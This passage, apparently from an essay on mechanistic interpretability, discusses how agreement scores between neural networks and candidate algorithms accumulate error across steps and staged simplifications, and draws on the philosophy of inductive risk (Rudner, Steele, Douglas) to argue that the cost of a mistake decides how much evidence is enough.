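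To see how errors spread, the researchers deliberately damaged the algorithm's first step by replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses, the expected share of formulas with at least one replacement is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and they measured an error of about 9.5%. The results of the single-step tests of the second and third steps didn't change, because those tests start from the network's own values, but the results of the whole-chain tests did. For the detailed version, mismatches rose from 18.2% to 21.2% in the neurons and from 1.3% to 3.2% in the final answer.

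The errors of the three separate steps add up to 28%, which guarantees only 72% agreement on the final answer, but the measured agreement was 97%. Most errors disappear in the third step because it doesn't matter which neuron is active as long as one is. The single-step tests would not have revealed the extra errors, and anyone relying on the 72% guarantee would have thought the algorithm far worse than it is.

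### What "exact" leaves open

The same experiments pose a problem for the view that only exact abstraction justifies saying without qualification that the network runs the algorithm. Random tests can only put an upper limit on how often failures occur. If n tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Palumbo and colleagues therefore report the perfect match on clauses as an error of up to 0.0000374, or about one in 27,000.

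A match also depends on which differences count. The clauses matched only when Palumbo and colleagues treated "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₁" as the same clause. When order counted, the mismatch was as high as 85%. They ignore the order because the rest of the network hardly reacts to it, which seems reasonable.

Their second, harder case is a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues had explained it in 2023 as a calculation with sines and cosines. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* reports that they had tested each step separately but not the steps chained together. The explanation passed all four kinds of test without a failure, provided that internal states with the same later effects counted as the same. When Palumbo and colleagues instead compared the second step's values rounded to one decimal place, the network and the algorithm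 never matched. They concede that treating states with the same effects as equal makes it harder to check the network's internal behaviour.

So even with the axioms, the strict view requires a judgement about which differences to ignore. The axioms don't set a limit on ε, and Palumbo and colleagues consider them necessary for a valid explanation but not always sufficient.

### Simplifying a simplification

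Errors can also add up when researchers simplify in stages. Someone might replace a large network with a smaller one, then explain the smaller one with an algorithm. If the two networks agree on 95% of tests, and the algorithm agrees with the smaller network on 95% of the same tests, the algorithm must agree with the large network on at least 90%. With a cut-off of 95%, both stages pass, but the algorithm may fail when compared directly with the large network. Exact abstraction doesn't have this problem. Rischel and Weichwald cite an earlier proof that if one model exactly transforms into a second, and the second into a third, the first exactly transforms into the third.

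Under some measures of error, unlike the share of mismatches, two successive simplifications can produce a total error larger than the sum of their separate errors. Rischel and Weichwald describe a room with two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100, and a temperature scale from 1 to 100. In the original model, both air conditioners affect the temperature. The first simplification ignores one of them, and the second ignores the other as well. The researchers compare the models' predictions when both air conditioners are set to 100, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. The first step has an error of 0.22 and the second has an error of 0.39, which sum to about 0.61, but the divergence between the original and final models is 1.52.

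The temperature is above its lowest value 39% of the time in the original model, but only about 1% of the time in the final model. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give about 1.2%.) Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the overall error can be arbitrarily large, no matter how small the errors of the two stages are.

Rischel and Weichwald propose a different measure, the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. If a fair coin decides which of two models to run, the distance measures how much the result reveals about which model ran. It is 0 if the result reveals nothing and 1 if the result always identifies the model. The error of a simplification is the largest such distance across all interventions on the simplified model. They prove that when a model is simplified in stages, the total error is never more than the sum of the errors at each stage. For the air conditioners, the stages have errors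 of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37.

Researchers can treat a measure like this as an error budget. If they can tolerate an error of 0.3 and the first stage uses 0.2, they have 0.1 left for the next. They can't do this with a verdict of "passed", so they have good reason to keep the number even after saying without qualification that the network runs the algorithm.

### What a mistake would cost

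None of this determines how large the budget should be. An old argument in the philosophy of science, called *inductive risk*, ties such decisions to the consequences of being wrong. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) starts from the claim that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists were that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

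A short calculation makes this precise. Suppose that relying on an explanation brings a gain of b if the explanation is right and a loss of c if it is wrong, and that not relying on it brings neither. If the chance that it is right is p, relying on it brings pb − (1 − p)c on average. This is above zero when

p > c / (b + c)

| Loss compared with gain | Relying pays if the chance of being right is above |
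|---|---|
| c = b/4 | 20% |
| c = b | 50% |
| c = 9b | 90% |
| c = 99b | 99% |

An engineer who uses an algorithm to guess where a bug is might save four hours if the algorithm is right and waste one if it is wrong, so a 25% chance that it is right is good enough. If a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, a 98% chance is too low.

Higher stakes also call for more tests. It takes 29 random tests with no failures to be 95% confident that an algorithm is right in at least 90% of cases, and 299 to be equally confident that it is right in at least 99%. The 95% confidence level is also a choice. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 5% and 1%.

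### When agreement can stand in for probability

Here p is the chance that the explanation is right about whatever we are relying on it for. The IIA equals p only under fairly demanding conditions.

A score gives the chance that the algorithm is right about a particular case only if that case is like a random draw from the cases in the test. An algorithm that agrees with a network on 99% of ordinary sentences doesn't have a 99% chance of being right about a sentence written to confuse the network. The score also doesn't give that chance if we know something that separates the case from the rest. In the network with the exception for 3, 8, the overall agreement is 99%, but the algorithm has no chance of being right about an input that ends in 3, 8.

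The test must also define a correct prediction the same way as the intended use does. If we want to know which internal change would alter an answer, the relevant figure is the success rate on swaps that should change the answer. As we saw, that rate can be 67% even when the IIA is 90%. With a loss of 9b, 90% is right at the limit and 67% is far below it.

The losses matter too, because they may be largest where the algorithm fails. The bank's algorithm, for example, is right about every customer message except the one in 1,000 that reports a stolen card. If a typical mistake costs 9b, the calculation requires the algorithm to be right about 90% of messages, and it is right about 99.9%. But if mishandling a stolen-card report costs 2,000b, then 1,000 messages bring a gain of 999b and a loss of 2,000b, and the bank would have done better without the algorithm.

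Even when all these conditions hold, the agreement rate is the chance of being right about a single case, not the chance that a general statement is true. An algorithm that ignores the customer's postcode may score 99% while the network uses the postcode in the remaining 1% of cases, which would make the statement "this network never uses the customer's postcode" false. If an explanation has ten steps that must all be right, p is the chance that the whole chain is right, which may be 60% when each step has a 95% chance.

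### Do costs have anything to do with explanation?

One objection is that the consequences of a mistake matter to what we should do, not to whether an algorithm explains a network. Suppose one person is writing a textbook and another is deciding whether a hospital may use a network, and both have the same test results for it. A mistake would be much worse for the second person. But the network produces its answers in the same way for both, so it would be odd if the algorithm explained those answers to the textbook writer and not to the other person.

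The objection is right about explanation, but it doesn't refute Rudner, who was writing about when to *accept* a hypothesis, not about what makes it true. The hospital can wait for more evidence without thinking the algorithm has stopped explaining anything. The consequences of a mistake therefore help settle how sure we should be before we say that the network runs the algorithm, especially if other people will act on what we say. How much agreement an explanation needs depends instead on the question we want answered. Whatever the stakes, the simple algorithm explains the answer to 5, 5, 2, 4 but not the answer to 5, 5, 3, 8. Saying "it depends on the purpose" mixes up these two kinds of dependence, which makes the purpose-relative view look more arbitrary than it is.

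Perhaps researchers could avoid this issue by reporting the score and letting others decide whether to say that the network runs the algorithm. Rudner considered a similar proposal, that scientists should only work out how probable a hypothesis is and let society decide whether to accept it. He replied that this doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. He was right, and a researcher who reports an IIA of 93% does have to accept that the code swapped the right activations and that the sample was fair. But it doesn't follow that the researcher also has to decide how sure a hospital should be.

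Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Steele loosens Rudner's assumption about how scientists must state their results, and appeals to the difference between private and public decisions. The form of a result also matters for networks. If a regulator's questionnaire offers only "explained" and "not explained", the person who fills it in has to choose a cut-off, however carefully the original paper reported its numbers.

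Value judgements can also come in before there is a score. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, uses studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, to argue that the consequences of error matter when scientists choose a method and describe their data, as well as when they interpret the results. Someone who scores an algorithm makes similar decisions, such as whether to count an ambiguous answer that a network may give after a swap as a match or a mismatch. Counting such answers as matches makes it easier to accept a bad explanation, and counting them as mismatches makes it easier to reject a good one. If the researcher reports only the final percentage, a hospital that would have preferred the stricter count can't work it out.
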